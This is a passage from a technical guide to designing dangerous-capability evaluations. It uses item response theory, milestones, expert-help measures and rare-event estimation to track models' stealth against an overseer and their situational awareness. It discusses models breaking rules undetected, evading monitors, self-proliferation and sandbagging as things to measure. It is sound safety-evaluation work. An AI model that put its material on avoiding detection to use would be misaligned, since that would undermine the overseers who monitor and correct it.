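Scores are most informative in the middle of the range, so task difficulty has to suit the models being tested. It also has to suit the purpose of the suite. A developer needs tasks just below the danger level to rule out danger, because a model that fails them has not reached that level. To get early warning, the developer also needs easier tasks, spread from what today's models can do up to the danger level, so that each improvement raises the score.

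### Ruling out danger or tracking progress

The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to choose test difficulty. To compare a new model with older ones, developers pick tests on which the models still score differently, whatever their absolute scores. To show that a model lacks an ability it would need to cause severe harm, they set the difficulty relative to a known level, often that of human experts. Using expert level as the reference assumes that risk becomes unacceptable only as models approach it.

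Educational testing has the same two designs. According to Baker's *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001), a screening test, which decides who is above or below a cut-off, should have questions whose difficulties are all as close to the cut-off as possible. A broad-range test should spread the difficulties evenly and as widely as practical, though this measures each level less precisely. Google's inability argument needs only a screening test because it concerns abilities the current model lacks, but predicting when the argument will stop working requires a broad-range test.

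The cut-off belongs below the danger level, like Google's alert thresholds, because a model could cross that level between two tests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual remedy, a safety buffer measured in months or extra training. Developers then look for a test result that a model would reach that far ahead of the danger level. A version of Google's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) allows the company to test more often, or move its alert threshold, if fast progress makes the buffer too small.

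*What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) argues that experts should agree on the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute at that stage does far less damage than one over the final results. This is difficult for stealth and situational awareness because Google defines its TCL too vaguely, as frontierrisk complained, for anyone to say which tasks lie just below it. A test builder could instead base the threshold on human performance, for example by setting it at tasks that experienced security professionals complete unnoticed half the time.

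### Item response theory

Item response theory puts models and tasks on a single scale. Its two-parameter version gives the chance P that a model solves a task in one attempt:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- **θ (theta)** is the model's ability.
- **b** is the task's difficulty, the ability at which a model solves it half the time.
- **a** is the task's discrimination, which sets how steeply the solve rate rises around that point.

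If a task's discrimination, a, is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty solves it 73% of the time. The success rate is 88% at two units above and 95% at three. At one, two and three units below, it is 27%, 12% and 5%. If a = 2, the success rate is already 88% at one unit above. A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every task the same discrimination.

Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the scale has no natural zero, and researchers usually set the average ability or the average difficulty to zero.

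Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* lists two of the theory's assumptions: for a given ability, success on one task doesn't affect the chance of success on another, and a task's parameters are the same whichever group of test-takers is used to estimate them. Outside reviewers said that nine of the eleven tasks in Google's suite depend on the same insight. If so, the suite probably violates the first assumption.

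The theory also gives a formula for how much each attempt reveals about a model's ability. This quantity, called information, is a²P(1 − P). It is greatest when P, the model's chance of success, is 50%, and it shrinks toward zero as P approaches 0% or 100%. With a = 1, an attempt provides 0.25 units of information at a solve rate of 50%, but less than 0.01 at a solve rate of 0.7%. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information from all attempts.

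*CalibratedRubric* (2026) notes that a task's information, added up over the whole ability scale, always equals its discrimination parameter, a. Making a task easier or harder therefore moves its information along the scale without changing the total. A test builder with eleven tasks has a fixed amount of information to distribute across the scale.

### An example with eleven tasks

Suppose a suite has eleven tasks with a = 1, and a model attempts each once. If all the difficulties are 3, a model with ability 0 has a 4.7% chance of succeeding at each task. Each attempt provides 0.045 units of information, so all eleven provide about 0.5, and the standard error is 1/√0.5, or about 1.4. The table repeats the calculation for three abilities and four ways of choosing the difficulties.

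| Difficulties of the eleven tasks | Standard error at ability −2 | At ability 0 | At ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 3 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Spread evenly from −2 to 8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Spread evenly from −2 to 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| One each at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and six at 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The suite with every task at 3 is the most precise for a model of ability 3 and nearly useless for one of ability −2. The weaker model's 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, extends more than seven units in each direction. That model would score zero 93% of the time. A successor with ability 0 would still score zero 59% of the time, so the suite would often show no change. On the suite spread from −2 to 8, the chance of a zero falls from 30% for the weaker model to 1% for its successor.

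The clustered suite is better for ruling out danger. Suppose the danger level is 4. A model at that level would have less than a 5% chance of solving five or fewer of the tasks at difficulty 3, so a developer could clear any model that solves five or fewer. This rule would clear a model with ability 2, safely below the danger level, 95% of the time. On the suite spread from −2 to 8, the developer would have to lower the limit to four tasks to keep the risk of clearing a dangerous model under 5%, and would then clear the same safe model only about half the time.

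Tasks far above the danger level contribute little to an early warning. Lowering the top of the spread from 8 to 4 improves precision at all three abilities in the table. The mixed suite in the last row is a reasonable compromise for a developer who needs to both track a trend and make a decision. It's less precise than the clustered suite at ability 3, but far more precise for weaker models.

#### Repeated attempts and steep tasks

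One attempt at each of eleven tasks is not enough to confirm even a large gain in ability. On the suite with difficulties spread from −2 to 8, the estimated difference between models with abilities of −2 and 0 has a standard error of 1.6, compared with a true difference of 2. Making four attempts per task would halve the standard error.

More attempts cannot replace a good choice of difficulties, though. With 50 attempts per task, the formula gives the clustered suite a standard error of only 0.5 at ability −2. But this estimate relies on about four expected successes in 550 attempts, and it assumes the curve has exactly the right shape far from the tasks' difficulty. Each task may also be easier or harder for a particular model than its difficulty implies, and repeating the task doesn't average this out. If these differences are typically about one unit, eleven tasks leave a standard error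 of at least 0.3 units however often the model attempts them.

Tasks with a high discrimination (a) need closer spacing. If two tasks have a = 3 and difficulties five units apart, a model halfway between them almost always solves the easier one and almost never solves the harder one, so the standard error of its estimated ability is about 10. Scores on such a suite stay flat for a long time and then jump, as Google's situational-awareness scores did. A spacing of up to about 4/a leaves no serious gaps, because even at 4/a, a model halfway between two tasks has a 12% chance of failing the easier one and the same chance of solving the harder one.

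### Setting difficulty before any model succeeds

Researchers normally estimate difficulties from test results, which doesn't work for tasks that no model has solved. In one of Baker's exercises, nobody answered the last question of a hard test correctly, so the software dropped it, along with the people who scored zero. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) left out every challenge in the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench that none of the tested models had solved, because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable. In a stealth suite, the tasks near the danger level are the most likely to go unsolved, so researchers have to estimate their difficulties another way.

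#### Human solve rates

The most direct way to estimate task difficulty is to test people. If professionals solve three tasks 73%, 50% and 27% of the time, and the discrimination parameter a is 1, the tasks are one unit apart in difficulty. Testing groups with different levels of skill extends the scale to a wider range of difficulties. For example, if experts solve a task half the time and novices solve it 5% of the time, its difficulty equals the experts' skill level and is about three units above the novices'.

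Small samples make these estimates very rough. If 20 people try a task once each and half succeed, its difficulty relative to the group's ability has a margin of error of about 0.9 units. With five people, the margin is about 1.8 units, so the interval covers more than half of the range from −2 to 4. The evaluator also has to match the conditions for people and models. The Frontier Model Forum lists the time people have, their access to outside resources, their incentives and their expertise as choices that affect a baseline. In a stealth task, people and models should face the same overseer, or their scores can't be compared.

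#### Human completion time

Timing people gives more detail than counting successes, and it works even for tasks that every expert eventually completes. Liu and colleagues compared human completion times with difficulties estimated from models' results on 170 tasks from METR. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, which explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty meant about 2.26 times as much human time. Starting from a 5-minute task, tasks spaced one unit apart would take people about 11, 26, 58, 130 and 295 minutes.

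The method depends on reliable data about how long the hardest tasks take people. METR's tasks take people from a few seconds to many hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, as the theory predicts when a suite gains tasks near a model's ability. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. Difficulty is therefore least certain for the hardest tasks, which matter most for an early warning.

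In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's human completion times come from a very small and biased sample. He also quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, two of which matter for stealth. METR's tasks involve no other agents and few punish mistakes, whereas a stealth task has an overseer and can end after a single mistake. A stealth task may take an expert only ten minutes and still be very hard, so completion time is a better measure of difficulty for situational-awareness tasks that involve a long search or repair than for stealth tasks.

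Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for models. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, 76.3% of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours were hard for AI agents, but so were 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to the demands of reading and operating a screen. A test builder who judges difficulty by how hard tasks are for people should therefore expect models to score at the floor on some supposedly easy tasks.

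#### Expert ratings and predictions

Expert judgment is cheaper than a baseline, but the Frontier Model Forum suggests adding a safety margin when expert judgment replaces direct evidence. The ratings are easier to use if the experts also rate some tasks of known difficulty, without knowing which ones they are. The test builder can then check whether the experts rank those tasks correctly and whether they overstate or understate the differences in difficulty.

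Liu and colleagues' test of AI raters shows why the distances between task difficulties matter. They asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate how long people would need for various tasks. On Cybench, both models got the order broadly right but consistently overestimated the times. On a software benchmark, their estimates fell in too narrow a range and barely separated the longer tasks. A test suite built from estimates like these would have gaps, because tasks that looked evenly and closely spaced in difficulty would be far apart.

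Statistical predictions of task difficulty are still weak. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to predict the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks without running any agents. They used features such as the length of the task description and how uncertain language models were when reading a written analysis of the task. The rank correlation with actual difficulty was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 when it didn't. If predicted and actual difficulty follow a joint normal distribution, these correlations correspond to ordering about 64% and 58% of pairs of tasks correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

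*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) reported more encouraging results on coding tasks, using details such as the reference solution and test cases. Krsteski and Meyer argue that the usual measure of success is misleading, because a predictor can raise its score by knowing which agents are strong. A predictor that assigned every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, where guessing gives 0.5. Ge and colleagues' method did beat a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate, so it captured something about the tasks themselves. For now, predictions may help a builder choose which candidate tasks to try on people first, but they are too weak to set a task's place on the scale.

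#### Families of graded tasks

A builder can also start with one task and vary a single feature to make easier and harder versions. Even if nobody knows the exact difficulties, their order should be clear, and some version should be easy enough for today's models.

Length is the simplest feature to vary. The table extends the earlier ten-step calculation to other lengths.

| Reliability per step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
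|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

A model that succeeds at each step 50% of the time would almost certainly fail all 50 attempts at the ten-step version but succeed at least once at the three-step version. The twenty-step version distinguishes between highly reliable models, whose scores on the shorter versions are all close to the maximum.

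Builders of stealth tasks can also vary how much of the model's work the overseer reviews or how demanding the hidden objective is. METR found that monitors detect harder hidden tasks more easily, so simpler and more complex versions of one objective would make a natural set of tasks of graded difficulty.

For situational awareness, the builder can vary how much the hints leave the model to work out. Between Google's normal and easier Max Tokens tasks, the builder could add a version that tells the model something in its setup is causing the trouble, or one that shows an error message mentioning an output limit.

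A feature chosen to set task difficulty may not change it in the expected direction. In *AgentTime* (2026), models predicted how long they would take to complete tasks, a form of self-knowledge. Their forecasts were closer to the actual times for longer tasks than for shorter ones. A test builder who assumed that longer tasks were harder to predict, and used length as the difficulty scale, would have put these tasks in the wrong order.

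Software can generate many versions of a task from a template. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that this is becoming more common in AI testing because published tasks leak into training data. A generator that controls difficulty can supply new tasks at every level, although the same trick may solve every task made from one template.

### Item response theory on AI benchmarks

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for defensive software security, shows what item response theory can add to a ranking of agents. Eleven agents attempted each of 250 tasks four times, and the researchers fitted a Rasch model to the results. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted solve rates for the top, middle and bottom groups of agents were 77%, 61% and 42%. The estimated difficulty of 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) was above the strongest agent's ability. About a quarter of the benchmark can therefore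 still measure improvement in the strongest agents, though the results can't show how far the difficulty of any unsolved tasks exceeds the agents' abilities.

Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the model and one for its scaffold. For a safety suite, this could help show whether a higher score comes from a more capable model or from better elicitation, as long as the data include each model with other scaffolds and each scaffold with other models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, applies a similar approach to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks.

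#### Few tasks and few models

Stealth suites have far less data than these benchmarks, and small samples produce large random errors. In Baker's example, the same 16 people take an easy, a medium and a hard test of ten questions each. After he puts the tests on a common scale, one person's estimated ability is 0.6 on the easy test, −0.4 on the medium one and −1.6 on the hard one, although the person's true ability doesn't change.

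The two-parameter version needs even more data because it estimates a steepness as well as a difficulty for every task. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a recommendation of at least 200 test-takers. Its two-parameter fit with 15 language models did not converge and gave abilities from −15.9 to 11.1, while the Rasch model worked and ranked the language models in the same order as their plain scores. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulties based on tens or even hundreds of models can be much less precise than those based on large human samples.

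Google has published results on about fifteen stealth and situational-awareness tasks for only a few models. That is too little data to reliably estimate both a difficulty and a steepness for each task. A test builder with so little data should use the Rasch model, take the difficulties mainly from human baselines, and report intervals rather than single numbers. The theory is still useful for planning, since the calculation for eleven tasks needs only rough guesses at the difficulties.

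A task's fitted difficulty also reflects anything else that affects how often models fail. Krsteski and Meyer point out that the task may be impossible, the grader may be strict, or models may already know the task. They suggest looking closely at tasks whose fitted difficulty differs greatly from the prediction. A task that is much harder than predicted may be broken, and one that is much easier may have leaked.

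### Do easier versions measure the same skill?

The main objection to graded tasks is that an easier version may not measure the same ability. Google's easier Max Tokens task, for example, removes the part that requires situational awareness and mostly tests whether the model can edit a file. Similarly, a stealth task with a very careless overseer may measure only whether the model can do the work.

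The objection is less damaging when the easier version tests a skill that the harder one also requires. A model that can't edit the file will fail both versions of Max Tokens, so failing the easy one is still good evidence that the model lacks the ability. Passing the easy version, however, gives little information about how close the model is to solving the hard one. To track progress, the builder needs evidence that the versions belong on one scale.

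Test designers can easily check whether stronger models do better on every version. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) used item response theory on results from 11 models to flag tasks that stronger models seemed to solve less often than weaker ones. The researchers sent these tasks for review in case the answer or scoring was wrong or the wording was ambiguous. They left the scores unchanged, which was sensible with so few models.

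*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) develops a more demanding check to examine 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, estimating that ability from both together should improve predictions of how models do on individual questions. A builder could apply this check to the easy and hard versions, treating them as two benchmarks. If combining them makes the predictions worse, the two versions probably measure different things.

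Control tasks can show whether a gain comes from general skill. The builder makes them by removing the overseer or the need to notice anything, while keeping the rest of the work the same. If a new model goes from 20% to 60% on the easier stealth tasks and from 25% to 65% on the controls, most of its gain could come from doing the work better.

The builder can also predict the next result. Suppose human baselines put two versions of a task at difficulties of 1 and 3, with a = 1, and a new model solves the easier one 60% of the time. Its ability is then about 1.4, and it should solve the harder one about 17% of the time, or about eight times in 50 attempts. The probability of failing all 50 by chance is only about one in 10,000, so if that happens, either the human difficulties are wrong for models or the harder version requires something that the easier one doesn't.

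While every model scores zero on the hard version, the models' results can't confirm that the two versions share a scale. In the meantime, the builder can give both versions to people. If those who do best on the easy version also tend to do best on the hard one, that supports using a single scale, though skills that are correlated in people may not be in models. Until models start to succeed on the hard version, the builder should report each version's solve rate separately instead of combining them into one ability score.

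## Getting a graded signal from tasks that models fail

When an easier version of a task would no longer test the same skill, a tester can keep the hard task and record more than success or failure, using intermediate steps, the amount of help a model needs, a continuous score, or a very large number of attempts. Google DeepMind used intermediate steps and the amount of help in its 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities. Other researchers have since found that both methods tend to give estimates that are too low.

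### Milestones

A milestone is an intermediate step that a model must complete to finish the task. The tester starts the model at each milestone, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and records how often it completes that milestone. If the model must complete the milestones in a fixed order, its chance of completing the whole task is the product of these success rates.

Suppose a task has four milestones and each model makes 50 attempts at each one.

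| | Milestone 1 | Milestone 2 | Milestone 3 | Milestone 4 | Estimated solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.6% |
| Newer model | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 4.3% |

The nearly sevenfold improvement is statistically significant, but it probably would not have been with 50 attempts at the whole task. The older model would have scored zero 73% of the time, and the newer one would have had only a 2% chance of reaching the six successes needed for a significant difference. The 200 partial attempts take about as much work as 50 full ones if the milestones are equally long.

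Google DeepMind used this method for tasks that tested whether a model could spread and sustain itself. On one of them, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind combined these failures into an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one try. Forty failures at the whole task would have given a limit of about 9%.

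The tighter limit assumes there is no other way to complete the task. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, using ten multi-step tasks, with 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. When a full attempt counted only if the model passed every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true solve rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for seven of the ten. The models had found routes that the milestones left out, so the estimates were generally too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

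A continuous measure can replace hand-picked milestones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks a rare behavior into increasingly severe levels, each fairly common among cases that reached the one before. If one case in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of the cases at each level reaches the next, the chance of reaching the fourth is 0.1^4, or 0.01%. In a stealth task, the levels could be the overseer's suspicion ratings, which would let the model take different routes.

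#### Milestones in a stealth task

The early steps of a stealth task are often ordinary work, so models may soon pass them almost every time and still fail the last one. Suppose a model attempts each of four steps 50 times and passes them 50, 49, 48 and 0 times. Its estimated solve rate for the whole task is zero, with an upper limit of about 5.5%, barely below the 5.8% limit from 50 failed end-to-end attempts. To learn more, the tester has to divide the last step into smaller ones or run many more attempts at it.

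An average of the milestone scores would hide this problem. The model passed 74% of its milestone attempts. If its predecessor passed the four milestones 25, 20, 15 and 0 times, its average was 30%. The average would then have more than doubled, even though neither model ever passed the step that required stealth.

Prepared starting points can also overstate a model's ability, because they give it an unsuspecting overseer and a clean record. A model that had done the earlier steps itself might have left traces. If a model passes each of four milestones 80% of the time from a clean start, its estimated chance of completing the whole task is 41%. If its own traces reduce the last three rates to 70%, 60% and 50%, the true chance is 17%. Evaluators can avoid this error by starting each milestone from one of the model's own successful attempts at the earlier steps, with the overseer's records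 intact.

As in the ten-step calculation, multiplying the rates gives the wrong answer when steps tend to succeed or fail together. If the overseer misses everything on one day in ten and nothing on the other days, multiplying gives a 1% chance of passing two milestones on the same day, but the true chance is 10%.

#### What a failure costs

A model in real use may get many tries, so the risk also depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyzed the record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They calculated how many tries a model could have before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169 tries, where each attempt at one milestone counts as a try. A computer-assisted proof raises this lower bound to 185. If the model keeps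 its progress, the answer is only 10.

The difference is just as large for a model that has some ability. With a 10% success rate at each of four milestones and 50 tries in total, a model that keeps its progress finishes the task 75% of the time, while one that starts over after every failure finishes less than 0.5% of the time.

In a stealth task, being caught may end the attempt and cancel all earlier progress, while an unnoticed failure may have no consequences. Suppose a task has four milestones, and on each try at a milestone the model succeeds 10% of the time, fails unnoticed 80% of the time and gets caught 10% of the time. If it can retry after unnoticed failures, it has a 50% chance of passing each milestone before it is caught, and a 6% chance of passing all four. Multiplying the four success rates gives 0.01%, because that calculation ignores retries. Testers should therefore record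 how many failures at each milestone the overseer noticed.

### Measured expert help

When a model could not get past a milestone, Google DeepMind measured how much help it needed. At each step, the software generated several possible next actions from the model and ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each. An expert went down the list and chose the first action that would make progress. If that action was in position i, the help counted as log2(i(i + 1)) bits of information. The first position counted as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the third as 3.6.

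The total also gives an estimated solve rate, because each step multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Suppose a task has three steps and the expert chooses the actions in positions 1, 3 and 2. The help totals 7.2 bits, and the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 0.7%. If the expert chooses positions 1, 1 and 2 for a newer model, the total falls to 4.6 bits and the estimate rises to 4.2%. The tester sees progress even if neither model can finish the task alone.

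However, Højmark and colleagues found that the estimated solve rates on their ten tasks had little relation to the true rates and were consistently too low. The main cause is that even the easiest step counts as one bit, which halves the estimate. A model that almost always completes ten easy steps would therefore get an estimate of 1 in 1,024.

A better method is to have the expert judge every proposed action and record the share that would make progress. If that share is 95% at each of ten steps, the estimated success rate is 60%. This takes more of the expert's time, and the estimate can still be too low if the model would have recovered from a bad action.

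Expert help is especially problematic in a stealth task because the expert may supply the skill being tested. An expert who rejects every action that would arouse suspicion is providing the stealth, leaving the model to do only the rest of the task. Hints cause the same problem in tests of situational awareness. For example, telling the model to look at the settings file gives away most of what the Max Tokens task tests.

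Testers can reduce the problem by recording help with ordinary work separately from help with staying unnoticed. If an older model needs 6 bits of each kind of help, and a newer one needs 1 bit for the work and 6 for staying unnoticed, the total falls from 12 to 7 although stealth has not improved. The separation depends on the expert's judgment, so two experts should rate some of the same attempts. The records contain advice on avoiding detection, so testers should restrict access to them.

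### Continuous scores and human baselines

Some tasks produce a score that a tester can use directly, without a pass mark. In a task like Strategic Rule Breaking, it could be the number of tickets resolved minus penalties. To make such scores easier to interpret, the tester can place them on a scale from 0%, the score of someone who follows every rule, to 100%, the average score of skilled people:

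normalized score = (model's score − rule-following score) / (human score − rule-following score)

If following the rules earns 20 points and skilled people average 50, a model that earns 26 points scores 20%, and its successor that earns 35 points scores 50%.

Another option is to record how people's scores rise with time. If people reach 26 points after one hour and 35 after three, the two models with those scores match one and three hours of human work. This works well when people improve steadily with time but, like task completion times, it is less suitable for measuring stealth.

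A small human sample can make the scale very imprecise. If the human average of 50 comes from five people whose scores have a standard deviation of 15, the margin of error is about 19 points. The successor's 50% could then be from about 31% to 132%, which is too wide a range to tell whether it is far below human level or above it. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because an error in the human average stretches or shrinks both scores by the same factor.

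A continuous score can also rise for reasons unrelated to stealth. Suppose the successor is faster and would get 33 points while following every rule. Breaking the rules unnoticed then adds only 2 points, compared with 6 for the older model. The tester therefore needs a separate rule-following baseline for each model.

Averages are also misleading when detected attempts score zero. A model that earns 30 points on every attempt without being detected has the same average as one that earns 60 on half its attempts and is detected on the rest, but overseers would soon catch the second model. A report should therefore give both the detection rate and the average score of undetected attempts.

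### Success in at least one of many attempts

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Solve rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The result is roughly k times p while it is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests. The model's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

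#### Averages over mixed tasks

The formula holds for a single task but not for the average of tasks with different solve rates. For example, a suite with one task at a 20% solve rate and another at 0.1% has an average solve rate of about 10%.

| Attempts per task | True average chance of at least one success | Formula applied to the average solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% |
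| 100 | 55% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 82% | Almost 100% |

After 100 attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the easy task but has only a 10% chance of having solved the hard one. Applying the formula to the average solve rate treats both tasks as moderately easy. When solve rates differ and the model gets more than one attempt, this always overstates the average chance of solving a task within those attempts.

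*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this effect on 128 math problems and 159 harmful requests. For each item, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average across a whole set usually improved much more slowly, following a power law, because a few very hard items needed far more attempts.

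If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). That leaves 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every task had a solve rate of 50%, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after 9 attempts.

A stealth suite should report each task separately, because extra attempts at the easier tasks can raise the average while the hardest one, which may be closest to the danger level, remains unsolved. The formula also stops applying if a model learns from its failures or if a detection makes the overseer more careful.

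#### Predicting the result of more attempts

A tester who has made b attempts at a task can estimate the chance of at least one success in any smaller number of attempts, k. The estimate is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the b include a success. With 2 successes in 50 attempts, the estimate for 10 attempts is 36%. With no successes, the estimate is always zero, and the method doesn't work when k is larger than b.

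Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared ways to predict results beyond that point. The usual approach fits a straight line to the average success rate on logarithmic scales, and it often predicted rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead estimated how solve rates vary across tasks, using a flexible bell- or U-shaped curve called a beta distribution, then applied the single-task formula to each solve rate and averaged the results. They also gave more attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes, because those tasks determine the success rate when k is large.

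Their predictions were the closest to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem, but their datasets had roughly 100 to 200 problems each. Four or five stealth tasks are far too few to show how solve rates vary, especially if most of the counts are zero.

### Estimating very small solve rates

Hu and colleagues kept sampling answers until a model had succeeded a set number of times, r, usually one or two. If this took K attempts, they estimated the solve rate as r/K. Easy questions needed few attempts, so most of the computing went to hard ones. The limit was about 100,000 attempts per question.

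Suppose a model's second success comes on attempt 5,000. The estimated success rate is 2/5,000, or 0.04%, but with only two successes the 95% interval runs from about 0.005% to 0.11%. The estimate is also biased upward, averaging about twice the true rate when sampling stops at the second success. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1), where the r-th success comes on attempt K, removes the bias, and waiting for ten successes would narrow the interval considerably.

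Rare grader mistakes become a serious problem at this scale. If a model's true solve rate is 0.01% and the grader wrongly passes one failed attempt in 1,000, about ten of every eleven apparent successes are false. Hu and colleagues removed movie titles that were common words from one test because models could hit on them by chance. In a stealth task, the overseer's misses also produce false successes, so someone should check every apparent success.

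The method also takes a lot of compute. At 100,000 attempts per stealth task, it would require 2,000 times as many as Google usually makes, and each attempt can involve many steps. Applying it only to the hardest milestone would take less compute.

#### Sampling from an altered copy

A tester can use fewer attempts through importance sampling, which means sampling from an altered copy of the model that succeeds more often. Each success is then weighted by how likely the original model was to produce the same output, relative to the copy. If the copy succeeds in 50 of 500 attempts, and each successful output was 1,000 times less likely from the original, the original's estimated solve rate is 10% divided by 1,000, or 0.01%.

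Angell and colleagues made their copies by shifting the model's internal activity toward harmful answers. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling does. But building the copy requires examples of the target behavior, which a tester may not have for a task that no model has solved.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this requirement by training the copy on a smoother measure of progress toward the event. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, a small older model, 95% of estimates were accurate to within a factor of about 16. Another method, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), moves toward a rare behavior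 in stages and gives fewer estimates of exactly zero.

It is unclear how well any of this would work for stealth. The largest model that Yang and colleagues tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, and stealth attempts can be very long. The correction multiplies together one ratio per token, so a consistent 1% difference per token grows to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. If the copy also misses a strategy that the original sometimes uses, the estimate will usually be too low. As with training that removes sandbagging, nobody should deploy the altered copy.

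### Extrapolating from small solve rates

Once testers can measure small solve rates, they can try to predict when those rates will become large. Hu and colleagues made such predictions for larger models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, kept the model the same and predicted what would happen with more prompts. Both groups used the logarithm of −log(p), which often follows a straight line even when p itself curves sharply.

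#### Larger models

Hu and colleagues assumed that the solve rate p depends on the number of parameters N in this way:

p = exp(−cN^(−α))

They estimated the constants c and α from smaller models. Suppose one model solves a task 0.01% of the time and a model twice as large solves it 0.1% of the time. If p is the solve rate, −ln(p) falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each further doubling also cuts it by a quarter, the next two models will solve the task 0.6% and 2% of the time. A test with 50 attempts per model would probably record no successes for the first three models, but estimates of their solve rates would already show the trend.

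In the real test, they trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They made a separate prediction for each question and averaged the predictions.

| Test | Predicted solve rate | Actual solve rate | Error relative to actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation, first set of models | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Code generation, second set | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
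| Understanding dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Guessing movies from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The accuracy is impressive, but the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one, and the 0.05% error that the paper emphasizes was the lowest of the four. The formula also failed on five of eight other tasks, all of which required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples. Performance on those five improved faster than the formula allows. Some estimates were missing for the remaining three because the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts.

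Hu and colleagues also proved that if every step of a task follows the formula, performance on the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. A straight line fitted to early progress on a stealth task could therefore predict danger earlier than it arrives. If the model finds a new strategy, danger could instead arrive earlier than the line predicts.

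Hu and colleagues' models differed mainly in size, but successive commercial models also differ in training, tools and elicitation. Without a series of comparable models, developers have no reliable horizontal axis for the trend line.

#### More prompts

Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether a behavior absent from a small test might appear in wide use. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model would show the behavior. They then fitted a straight line relating the ten highest probabilities to how rare such prompts were, and extended the line to larger numbers of prompts.

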